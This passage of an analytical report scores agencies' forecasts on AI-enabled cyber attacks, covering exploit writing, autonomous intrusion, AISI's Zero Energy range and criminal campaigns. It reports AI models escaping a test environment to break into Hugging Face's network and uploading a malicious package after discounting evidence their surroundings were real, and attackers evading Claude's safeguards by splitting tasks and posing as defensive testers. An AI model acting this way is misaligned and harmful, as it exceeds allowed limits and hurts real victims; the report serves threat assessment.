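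One result from September 2026 is evidence against AI's ability to find zero-days. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine frontier models on a planted flaw and on a genuine flaw, new to the models, in a large software library. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the models scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but all nine scored zero on the genuine one. This is a good reason to distrust tests that use planted flaws, but much weaker evidence that AI can't find real ones. A tool that misses one flaw may still find hundreds of others, and AI had already found hundreds in Firefox by then.

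The number of fixes is the clearest sign of AI's effect. Martin reports that Horne said in November 2026 that major technology companies were repairing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand in October. Many of the Linux vulnerabilities are probably minor, because since 2024 the kernel's maintainers have assigned vulnerability numbers to almost any fix that might affect security. Horne also credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster, but did not say how many of these vulnerabilities AI had found.

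Each patch removes a flaw that an attacker might have discovered and used as a zero-day, but it also makes the flaw known to everyone. With the surge in patches, a company that needs a month to test and install updates now has far more of them waiting at any time. By late September 2026, the surge had not led to a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In early November, experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

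### Writing working exploits

The NCSC's forecast that exploit writing would continue to depend on human experts became doubtful within months. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, University of Illinois, April 2024) reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 had exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. The sample was small, and many of the flaws were in websites and minor programs, where exploits tend to be simpler than in an operating system.

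Forescout's tests suggest that most models were still poor at this work a year later. In 2025, 93% failed to develop exploits. By 2026, half could produce a working exploit without help, and Forescout thought the best two were easy enough for inexperienced attackers to use. One of them, Kimi K2.5, is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's supervision.

Epoch AI's review put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend in exploitation. Three results from the autumn of 2026 show how far the technology moved after that:

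| Who | Result | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW, a security company | A chain of three Chrome flaws that ran code on Windows | Six days |
| Anthropic, with an unreleased model | Five working exploit chains across Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux | – |
| OpenAI | 948 working exploits for Linux | 30 hours, $1.2 million |

XBOW's result is the most relevant to attackers because its researchers used a model that the public could buy (The Hacker News, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model*, 2026). The article's headline values the chain at $250,000. Google has fixed all three flaws. The researchers were experts working with the model, so the result better fits the NCSC's 2025 view that AI helps skilled people than the idea that it lets novices break browsers.

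Anthropic's five chains came from laboratory tests of a model that outsiders could not use, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), and developers have patched the flaws the company reported. Such tests show what attackers may be able to do once they can use comparable models.

OpenAI's experiment was the largest. Its system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and turned 55% of them into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). That works out at about $1,270 per exploit. Such an exploit is useful only to an attacker who already has some access to the machine. Still, many system owners often postpone fixing a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, because they assume an expert would need weeks to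 develop an exploit, and at this price that assumption no longer holds for this type of flaw.

### Using unknown flaws in real attacks

Google published the first known case in May 2026. Its analysts had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped develop. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the attacker planned to use it in a wide-scale attack, which Google's discovery "may have prevented". The exploit got past the second log-in check on a web-based administration tool, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*, and Google thought the attacker was unlikely to have used Mythos.

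This case is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. Google wrote that it "believes" AI helped with the exploit, so a person may still have found the flaw. If Google stopped the attack, there may also have been no victims.

A case from November 2026 is much stronger. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI agents working for a suspected China-linked group found a zero-day in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, and used it to take full control of a university's server. Amazon linked the operator to China, according to *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace* (Bailey, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents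 Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, 2026). At first no fixed version existed, but the developers had released one by 25 November.

*Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the agents spent a day failing to break in by other means before they turned to the new flaw. The agents were looking for any way in and found a flaw that nobody had reported, so the attackers may not have set out to find a zero-day. A human attacker might have given up or moved to an easier server, because searching an obscure program for flaws takes a specialist's time. If agents make that search much less work, obscure programs lose some of the protection they had because nobody bothered to examine them.

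MONAI Label is also an easier target than a browser or an operating system, which professional researchers examine constantly. The case shows that zero-days found with AI have reached real victims, but not that attackers have used AI to break into well-defended software such as Chrome. XBOW's work suggests that a skilled group could do so.

The NCSC had expected the gains to go to skilled attackers who could fine-tune models or build their own. The group behind the MONAI Label attack directed its agents with Cairn, a free framework that anyone can download. One day after Zorz's article appeared, the NCSC named Cairn in a blog post as one of the tools it was watching, and wrote that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. This conflicts with the article only if the NCSC meant attacks everywhere. If it meant incidents that British organisations had reported, an attack on one university server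 may not have been among them.

Yearly totals don't show a surge in zero-day attacks through 2025. Google's analysts counted about 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, fewer than 80 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The 2026 total will be the first to cover the period after Mythos Preview, but it will be an imperfect test of the forecasts. It will include only zero-days that someone noticed, and better AI tools could help defenders notice more. It also won't separate flaws that AI found from flaws that people found. There is currently strong evidence of AI discovery in one case, and it is probable in another. Attackers exploit roughly 90 known zero-days a year, so AI is still a small part of the known problem.

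### Exploiting known flaws faster

The time that attackers need was falling long before AI could have caused it. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, calculates the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation:

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |

Nearly all of this decline happened before language models could write useful exploits. Attackers had become better organised, and researchers were publishing exploit code sooner. The NCSC was right to say in May 2025 that the time had "shrunk to days", but AI had contributed little to the trend. Even without any new technology, a forecast that the time would fall further would probably have been correct.

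The time attackers take to exploit a flaw also has little room left to fall. A drop from 63 days to five creates a serious problem for a hospital that patches monthly, but a further drop to five hours makes little difference because the hospital was already too slow. The further drop matters most to organisations that patch within a week, which used to be fairly safe. The Cyber Centre's "hours" would be a real change for them, although the agency gave neither a number of cases nor an average.

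AI's part in such attacks is easier to establish than its effect on the average. Google reported in November 2026 that an AI framework had turned flaws into working attacks on real organisations. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) specifies that the flaws already had patches and that the framework needed no human input. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) links this to a wider move by states and criminals to multi-agent frameworks to speed up intrusions.

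The NCSC's incident handlers reported much the same in November, describing a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. They wrote that a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, "can be found in minutes". Neither is strictly a software flaw, because the software works as designed and the owner has set it up badly, so faster patching would not help.

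Older methods still account for most intrusions. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large British organisations began with exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or exploitation of remote services, according to Constantin. Both kinds of exploitation usually involve software flaws, but the NCSC's figure doesn't break down the 88% by method or show which incidents involved attackers using AI.

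### Outcomes for the four claims

Only the NCSC's forecasts are specific enough to score. The January 2024 forecasts expired on 24 January 2026, and the May 2025 forecasts run at least to the end of 2026. The scores use the midpoint of each yardstick range.

| Claim | Forecast | Lenient rule | Brier score | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps find flaws | "Likely", January 2024 | Came true | 0.12 | Cannot be determined |
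| AI helps write exploits | "Likely", January 2024 | Came true | 0.12 | Cannot be determined |
| AI improves skilled attackers' discovery and use of zero-days | "Highly likely", May 2025 | Came true | 0.02 | Still open |
| AI shortens the time to exploit known flaws | "Almost certainly", May 2025 | Still open | – | Still open |

The lenient rule for finding flaws and writing exploits requires AI to have done the work on real software by the deadline. Big Sleep, the AI Cyber Challenge and the Illinois experiment meet it. The strict rule requires proof that attackers themselves had gained from AI in this way by January 2026, and the public evidence from that period comes almost entirely from defenders and researchers.

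The lenient rule for zero-days requires one confirmed attack using a flaw that AI found, and the MONAI Label case satisfies it. The strict rule also requires the attackers to be the type the NCSC described, using models they had adapted or built. Amazon linked the attack to China, which makes a well-resourced group plausible, but the use of a free framework suggests that the NCSC may have overestimated what attackers need.

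The claim about speed remains unresolved even under the lenient rule, which requires a published average below the May 2025 level and evidence that AI contributed to the fall. The cases in Google's November report provide some of that evidence. They also support the NCSC's separate, easier forecast that AI would "almost certainly" improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws. That forecast has come true and scores 0.0006.

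The 2024 forecast of "limited uplift" cannot be scored strictly because the NCSC never said how much uplift would count as limited. Public evidence up to the deadline fits the forecast. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than three months after the forecast expired, and Google published its first case of an AI-developed zero-day a month later. The same forecast would probably have been wrong if it had covered three years instead of two.

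## What did the agencies expect on autonomous intrusion, and what happened?

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit are single steps in an attack. An intruder also has to decide what to try next, move through an unfamiliar network and recover from mistakes. In May 2025 the NCSC judged the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027", a chance of about 25–35% on the British yardstick.

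By December 2026, AI models had taken over a well-protected simulated network without help, and models from several AI companies had entered real organisations' systems during tests that went wrong. Yet in late November Canada's Cyber Centre still said that people were choosing the targets and overseeing the attacks. Whether the NCSC's forecast has failed depends mainly on what "fully automated" and "advanced" mean.

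### A scale of autonomy

"Autonomous" can describe anything from a chatbot that suggests the next command to a program that picks its own victims. The scale below ranks intrusions by how many decisions people still make.

| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answers questions and suggests commands | Carry out the attack |
| Single steps | Does one job, such as writing an exploit | Plan the attack and connect the steps |
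| Linked stages | Carries out several stages in a row | Choose the target, approve important moves, correct mistakes |
| Whole operation | Carries out every stage, from reconnaissance to theft or damage | Choose the target and the goal |
| Own targets | Also decides whom to attack | At most, set a general aim |

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a scenario that resembles the top of the scale, in which future AI systems conduct entire attacks "without human involvement". It warns that such attacks would make it harder for people to de-escalate a conflict. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber security is also close to "whole operation". A model reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A model can also qualify by doing a single step extremely well, if it can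 develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help.

The hardest distinction to make is between linked stages and a whole operation. A human in the loop is directing the attack if they read the evidence before deciding whether the AI may break into a server, but not if they press "continue" six times without reading anything.

The scale also does not measure difficulty. In 1988 the Morris worm found its own targets and spread to thousands of computers with nobody directing it, so attacks that are fully automated in this sense have existed for decades. The NCSC's forecast would therefore have been wrong when it was published if it had not been limited to "advanced" attacks. The worm could only repeat the few techniques its author had given it, while an advanced attack has to adapt to a network that its author has never seen.

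### The judgments on the scale

Germany's BSI wrote in April 2024 that no AI tool could yet break into arbitrary networks on its own. It thought such a tool was unlikely in the near future, but said AI could already automate parts of an attack. The NCSC's May 2025 forecast included a probability and a date. It also said skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop" but would "almost certainly" keep experimenting with automating some stages, such as finding flaws and changing malware quickly to avoid detection.

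France's ANSSI wrote in early 2026 that no AI system had yet shown it could carry out every stage of an attack alone. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said in October 2026 that attacks were "not yet fully autonomous", and repeated this in November. ENISA's 2025 report and the American assessments for 2025 contain no scorable forecast on autonomous intrusion. NCSC NZ mentions "autonomous task execution" as a strength of the newest models but does not forecast autonomous attacks.

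| Date | Agency | Judgment | Highest level it accepts | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | BSI | No tool can break into arbitrary networks alone, and none is likely soon | Single steps | Present, and a forecast with no date |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | Linked stages | Forecast |
| Early 2026 | ANSSI | No AI system has shown it can carry out every stage alone | Linked stages | Present |
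| October and November 2026 | Cyber Centre | Attacks "not yet fully autonomous" | Linked stages | Present |
| November 2026 | NCSC | Attackers will highly likely still need people | Linked stages | Forecast, to 2028 |
| 1 December 2026 | NCSC | The latest models could perhaps compromise some British networks | Whole operation | Present ability |

The BSI and ANSSI described what AI systems can do, while the Cyber Centre described what attackers do with them. In May 2025, the NCSC made a forecast about the development of automated attacks and explained it by claiming that attackers will need skilled people. A laboratory test can refute that claim even if no criminal ever runs an automated attack.

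The NCSC's November 2026 judgment that people will "highly likely" still be needed implies a chance of about 10–20% that attackers can do without them. It is surprising that this is lower than the 25–35% of May 2025, since the new forecast reaches a year further and the models had become far better. The two judgments may not describe quite the same event, so the drop doesn't prove that the agency had become more sceptical. Constantin reports that the NCSC's annual review, published the same month, called it "almost certain" that AI would act as a force multiplier. That fits the idea that people remain in charge, because a force multiplier adds to what human attackers can do.

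### The espionage campaign of 2025

Four months after the NCSC's forecast, attackers used AI to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that it had detected the campaign in mid-September, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases.

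The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless and telling Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude then researched the targets, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion to make decisions, such as whether to move from research to exploitation and which data to take.

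This places the campaign at linked stages. The 80–90% figure measures how much labour the attackers saved, but it is a much weaker guide to how far they could have stepped back, because a person who does 10% of the work may still make all the decisions that matter. Claude's results also needed checking, since they sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a secret discovery. The group relied mostly on ordinary security testing tools, so the campaign was not especially advanced. Critics complained that Anthropic had published few technical details, but even on the company's own account the campaign doesn't contradict the May 2025 forecast. It looks much like the "human-machine teaming" that the NCSC had described.

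The campaign is harder to reconcile with the uplift table of January 2024, in which the NCSC expected AI to provide "minimal uplift" at most in lateral movement. Claude was moving through victims' networks 20 months later, within the two years the table covered.

### Storm-0940 and ARTEX

The campaign that Microsoft disclosed in October 2026 was much larger. A Chinese group that the company calls Storm-0940 used an agentic framework called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the attackers sometimes went from selecting a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. ARTEX helped identify targets, tested passwords and explored the systems it got into.

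The Cyber Centre doesn't give an average or say how many cases "some" covers, so three hours may be the record rather than typical. It also notes that none of the techniques were new. The attackers gained from linking them and repeating them across many targets at once. For now, sophisticated defenders can detect much of the activity because it is widespread and noisy. Storm-0940 therefore ranks above the 2025 campaign for scale but isn't clearly more advanced.

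The two Canadian statements about targets are in some tension. The framework could search for targets, yet people "still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation". Both can be true if the software draws up a list and a person approves it. But a person who approves a list of several hundred names has chosen them only in a weak sense, so this part of the campaign is closer to the top of the scale than the Cyber Centre's summary suggests.

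Any attacker can now do something similar, because ARTEX was publicly available until its developer closed the source code on 8 October 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in November that people had copied the project more than 12,000 times before the closure. Researchers and defenders probably hold many of the copies. But servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations in several sectors for months, and the agency had not linked this activity to any group. It stressed that a targeted organisation has not necessarily been compromised.

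In September 2026 the Cyber Centre also warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet. The attacks affected factories, energy and water suppliers, chemical plants and food producers. The warning matters for the autonomy debate because these systems are often poorly protected, and an AI doesn't need advanced skills to do damage there.

Other cases from 2026 come closer to a whole operation. Google reported in November that an AI framework had written and launched exploits without human input, but these are only the first stages of an intrusion. The agents that found a zero-day in MONAI Label took full control of a university's server, after people had set them to work on it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consulting firm Booz Allen, also mentions a suspected Chinese operation in mid-August. It says the attackers had "reportedly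 deployed autonomous capabilities" against several government organisations in an Asian country, but doesn't explain what people still did.

### Intrusions by AI companies' own models

The most autonomous intrusions were accidental. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases, according to Martin, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

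*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four incidents involving Anthropic's models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

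The incidents may not belong at the top of the scale, even though nobody at Anthropic picked the victims. The models may have mistaken real systems for the simulated ones that people had told them to attack, in which case they didn't deliberately choose these victims.

An intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is stronger evidence of skill. According to Booz Allen, in July 2026 a model found new vulnerabilities by itself, escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live network. OpenAI has since said that its Astra model "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", which suggests that another of its models was. The intrusion required vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, so it was advanced by most definitions, and no person directed the model towards Hugging Face.

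Booz Allen concludes that the model "autonomously completed the cyber kill chain in the real world". The firm treats the kill chain, also called an attack chain, as complete once the attacker controls the network. The claim would need more evidence if the definition required theft or damage. Booz Allen also has an interest in a dramatic reading, since it sells cyber services to the US government and uses the case to call for more spending on AI offence and defence.

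These accidents are good evidence of what AI models can do, although there is a reasonable argument for leaving them all out. The NCSC was writing about threats, which need someone with hostile intent, and AI companies give their models more computing power and fewer restrictions than most criminals could arrange. But the lack of intent made little difference to the staff who had to remove the intruder from Hugging Face's network.

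### Range tests before Zero Energy

The cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let researchers measure autonomy directly, because they know exactly what help the model received.

One of AISI's earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company, with a route built in for an attacker to find. No publicly released model had finished it before April 2026, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that by May, Mythos was succeeding in six of ten attempts and had become the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

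ANSSI had said that no AI system had carried out every stage alone, and these results made that statement outdated within a few months at most. They conflicted less with the NCSC's judgment, because a weakly defended network with a planted route is a poor example of an advanced target.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted attack route (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

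The network has separate parts for corporate, management and research systems. Each is its own "forest" in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, so an attacker who controls one part doesn't automatically control the others. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity.

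Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login. AISI gave it the goal of obtaining the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section, but no plan for doing so. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
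| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so its true success rate on this range is probably above 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) uses that time in its headline, but a typical run took almost three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one.

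AISI was most struck by how the models got in. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The Morris worm, by contrast, used a fixed list of tricks, so this behaviour supports calling the attack advanced.

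Assessments can quickly go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in tests from 10 to 13 November. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". So the people who built the test also underestimated the models, even though they had far more recent information than the NCSC's analysts had in May 2025.

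### Nobody was defending the network

Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no person or AI investigated alarms, disconnected machines or changed passwords during the attack. The results are therefore not evidence that a model can avoid detection or keep its access once defenders respond.

How much this matters depends on how closely the victim watches its network. A bank with analysts on duty all night would have 15 hours to notice a typical attack. A small manufacturer attacked just after its only administrator leaves at 6 p.m. on Friday would lose its network by about 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, and might not find out until Monday.

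A router setup error also helped the models by letting them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as starting from an assumed compromise. The test therefore measured movement inside a network much better than entry from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

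Other conditions made the task easier. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that helps protect password hashes, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its models in public use, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers approved security users a more permissive version and monitors how they use it.

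Some conditions made the task harder, or at least unrealistic. The models had no internet access, and the network had no employees to deceive, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old machines found on real networks. A small, tidy network is quicker to explore but has fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

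AISI also considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision in November to place GPT-6.2 Astra in its "Critical" category. The institute agrees that the models can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. On the scale of autonomy, that is almost a whole operation. Only the final step is missing, because obtaining a hash gives an intruder control but does no harm in itself.

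### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its own interpretation of the result on 1 December 2026, the same day as AISI. In his blog post, Peter Haigh called it "a significant step up in cyber capability". He also cautioned that it "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

In the post, the NCSC says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially at organisations that fail to meet its basic security standards. It expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

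This forecast is nearly impossible to score. "Possible" isn't on the yardstick, "perhaps likely" could mean 40% or 70%, and "a proportion" could be 1% of networks or half of them. The hedging is easier to defend as advice. The NCSC had one set of tests on one simulated network, and no basis for a percentage. A stronger claim could also have led readers to think ordinary precautions were pointless, when the post's main advice was to take systems off the internet where possible and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)".

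The post's forecast for open-weight models is much clearer. AISI's work suggests that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months, so the NCSC expects that comparable cyber capability will "likely" reach them during 2027. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, would be available between mid-March and mid-May. The NCSC's forecast covers the whole year, which leaves more than seven months for delays.

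This change would matter more to attackers than another improvement in the leading models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, which is how Anthropic stopped the 2025 campaign. Nobody can do this once a criminal has a copy of the model, and the criminal could try to remove the kind of safeguards that AISI had to ask OpenAI to disable.

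The forecast could count as correct if an open-weight model released by 31 December 2027 solves Zero Energy in most of its attempts under the same conditions. AISI intends to change the range, so it would need to keep a copy of the original to apply this rule.

### Has the May 2025 forecast failed?

The answer changes with each part of the definition. In the table, "came true" counts against the NCSC, with a Brier score of 0.49.

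| What counts as a fully automated, advanced attack | Closest case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI links stages under human direction, against real organisations | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Came true |
| AI runs the whole operation on a weakly defended range | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Came true |
| AI runs the whole operation on a hardened range without active defenders | Zero Energy, November 2026 | Came true, if control of the network is enough |
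| AI takes control of a real network using new flaws, even by accident | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Came true, on Booz Allen's account |
| The same, but ending in theft or damage | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cannot be determined |
| Attackers pick a real target and AI does the rest, with basic techniques | Storm-0940, 2026 | Still open |
| The same, with skills that most criminals lack | MONAI Label, November 2026 | Still open |
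| Attackers also let AI choose the target | None confirmed | Still open |

Automating several linked stages is too low a bar for "fully automated". The NCSC said in the same paragraph that it expected attackers to automate parts of the chain, so it can't have meant only that. Counting a success on a cyber range is more defensible, but the assessment is about the threat from hostile groups, and few readers in 2025 would have thought a government test was the kind of attack it warned about.

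The forecast most naturally refers to a deliberate and skilled attack on a real organisation in which humans make no decisions after choosing the target. On that reading, it is still unresolved. The closest case is MONAI Label, but public accounts don't establish that the operators didn't intervene, or that the agents completed the attack by stealing or damaging anything.

The NCSC based its forecast on the view that attacks would still need skilled people, and that view has held up less well than the forecast itself. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network without a skilled person's help, although nobody was defending the network and the model started with partial access. Attackers may still choose to keep people involved even when they don't need to, for example to avoid detection or because a state wants to control which secrets its hackers steal.

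The other agencies took less risk. The BSI set no date for its "near future", so its forecast can't be scored. ANSSI's statement fits the public evidence at the time. Canada's claim that cyber attacks are "not yet fully autonomous" is true of the deliberate attacks the Cyber Centre describes. But the claim covers all cyber attacks without qualification, and the Hugging Face intrusion, three months before the claim, may be a counterexample.

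The deadline now matters a great deal. If "to 2027" means up to the start of that year, the forecast will be correct as long as no attack of this kind happens in the next few weeks. If 2027 is included, the forecast also requires that no such attack happen during the year in which the NCSC expects anyone to be able to download a model this capable.

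## Who was expected to gain most from AI, and who did?

The agencies' judgments about who would gain most from AI seem to conflict. The NCSC judged in January 2024 that AI "lowers the barrier" for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists, and Canada's Cyber Centre judged similarly that October. But the NCSC also thought the more sophisticated uses were "highly likely" to stay with attackers who had good training data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking. In May 2025 it went further and wrote that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations.

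### How both judgments can be true

The judgment on novices is about the minimum skill needed for a simple attack to work, while the judgment on states is about the hardest attacks. A beginner who can now steal a dental practice's patient records still can't stay undetected in a defence ministry's network for two years.

The claim about novices would be wrong if unskilled people kept failing at the same steps with AI as without it. A good way to test this would be to randomly give beginners either an AI model or only a search engine, and count how many in each group broke into a practice network. Police files would also help if investigators recorded what arrested hackers could do before they had AI. The claim about states would be wrong if a small gang with a rented or free model did something that used to require an intelligence service, such as breaking into a closely watched network with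 several zero-days.

The two judgments would also become hard to reconcile if one general-purpose model could do the difficult parts for anybody. In 2024 the NCSC thought this wouldn't happen soon, mainly because there was too little training data.

### Did attackers need their own training data?

The NCSC wrote that AI could generate malware that evades security filters, but only if it was trained on good examples of exploits. It thought the barriers to automating reconnaissance, social engineering and malware on a large scale were "all primarily related to data". It expected that after 2025, data from successful thefts would "almost certainly" improve attackers' AI and make their next operations faster and more precise. This implies that groups that had already stolen a lot of data would benefit most from AI.

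This reasoning assumes that attackers train their own models. In most of the public cases since then, attackers or researchers used models that AI companies had trained. The Illinois researchers who exploited known flaws in April 2024 used OpenAI's GPT-4. The Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude Code, and XBOW's researchers built their Chrome exploit chain with a model that anyone could buy. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that any of them needed a private store of exploits.

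Data probably became less of a bottleneck because it is easy to check automatically whether an exploit works. A developer can therefore train a model by letting it practise on test systems, without collecting thousands of examples of real attacks. AI companies still need huge amounts of data and computing power, but attackers don't have to supply either.

The NCSC had partly allowed for this. It saw a "realistic possibility" that data, expertise and money would matter less over time as better models spread, and noted that public models already largely removed the need for attackers to build their own, especially for simple operations such as spear-phishing. Using 45%, the midpoint of the range for "realistic possibility", the forecast would have a Brier score of 0.30 if it came true, slightly worse than a 50% guess. But "over time" sets no deadline, so the score shouldn't be included in an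 average.

By May 2025 the NCSC thought most groups below the top tier were "almost certain" to concentrate on using or adapting commercial and open-source models. That prediction has held up well, although many groups were already doing so. The agency still listed quality training data among the things a state would need to use AI to its full potential. This may be right for malware that has to evade a particular security product, because an intelligence service could train a model on its own malware collection and test the results against that product. Outsiders cannot tell whether any service has done this.

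### Lone criminals and ready-made tools

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report contains two cases that journalists often cite as proof that AI helps novices. In one, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, chose which files to take, and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

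The extortion case Anthropic described is good evidence that one person with AI can do work that used to take a team. It is much weaker evidence about novices, because Anthropic called the criminal "sophisticated". Someone who already knows how an extortion scheme works can tell an AI what to do next and notice its mistakes.

The other case fits the claim about novices better. A seller based in the UK used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. It could encrypt files and had features to avoid detection, but Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or fixed the core parts without AI. The case shows that a person of limited skill could make ransomware, but the report doesn't establish how many people bought it or whether it harmed anyone.

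Amazon described a larger operation in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker looked for devices whose control panels were open to the internet and tried weak passwords, without needing a software flaw. When a network was better protected, the attacker usually gave up and moved on to an easier one. AI helped an unskilled attacker reach more victims, but helped much less with harder targets.

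By November 2026, ready-made tools had made this kind of attack easier still. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors were telling the NCSC about incidents involving agentic frameworks designed for authorised security testing. Attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Resellers make it harder for an AI company to keep criminals out, because the company sees the reseller's account, not its customers. ARTEX was the most prominent framework and was reportedly used in an incident that compromised the European Commission.

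The NCSC also wrote that the tools these AI agents use "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. AI can still lower the barrier for novices, because an agentic framework can choose which tool to run, read the output and decide what to do next. Those steps were the hard part for beginners, since password-guessing programs and network scanners were already easy to get and are often free.

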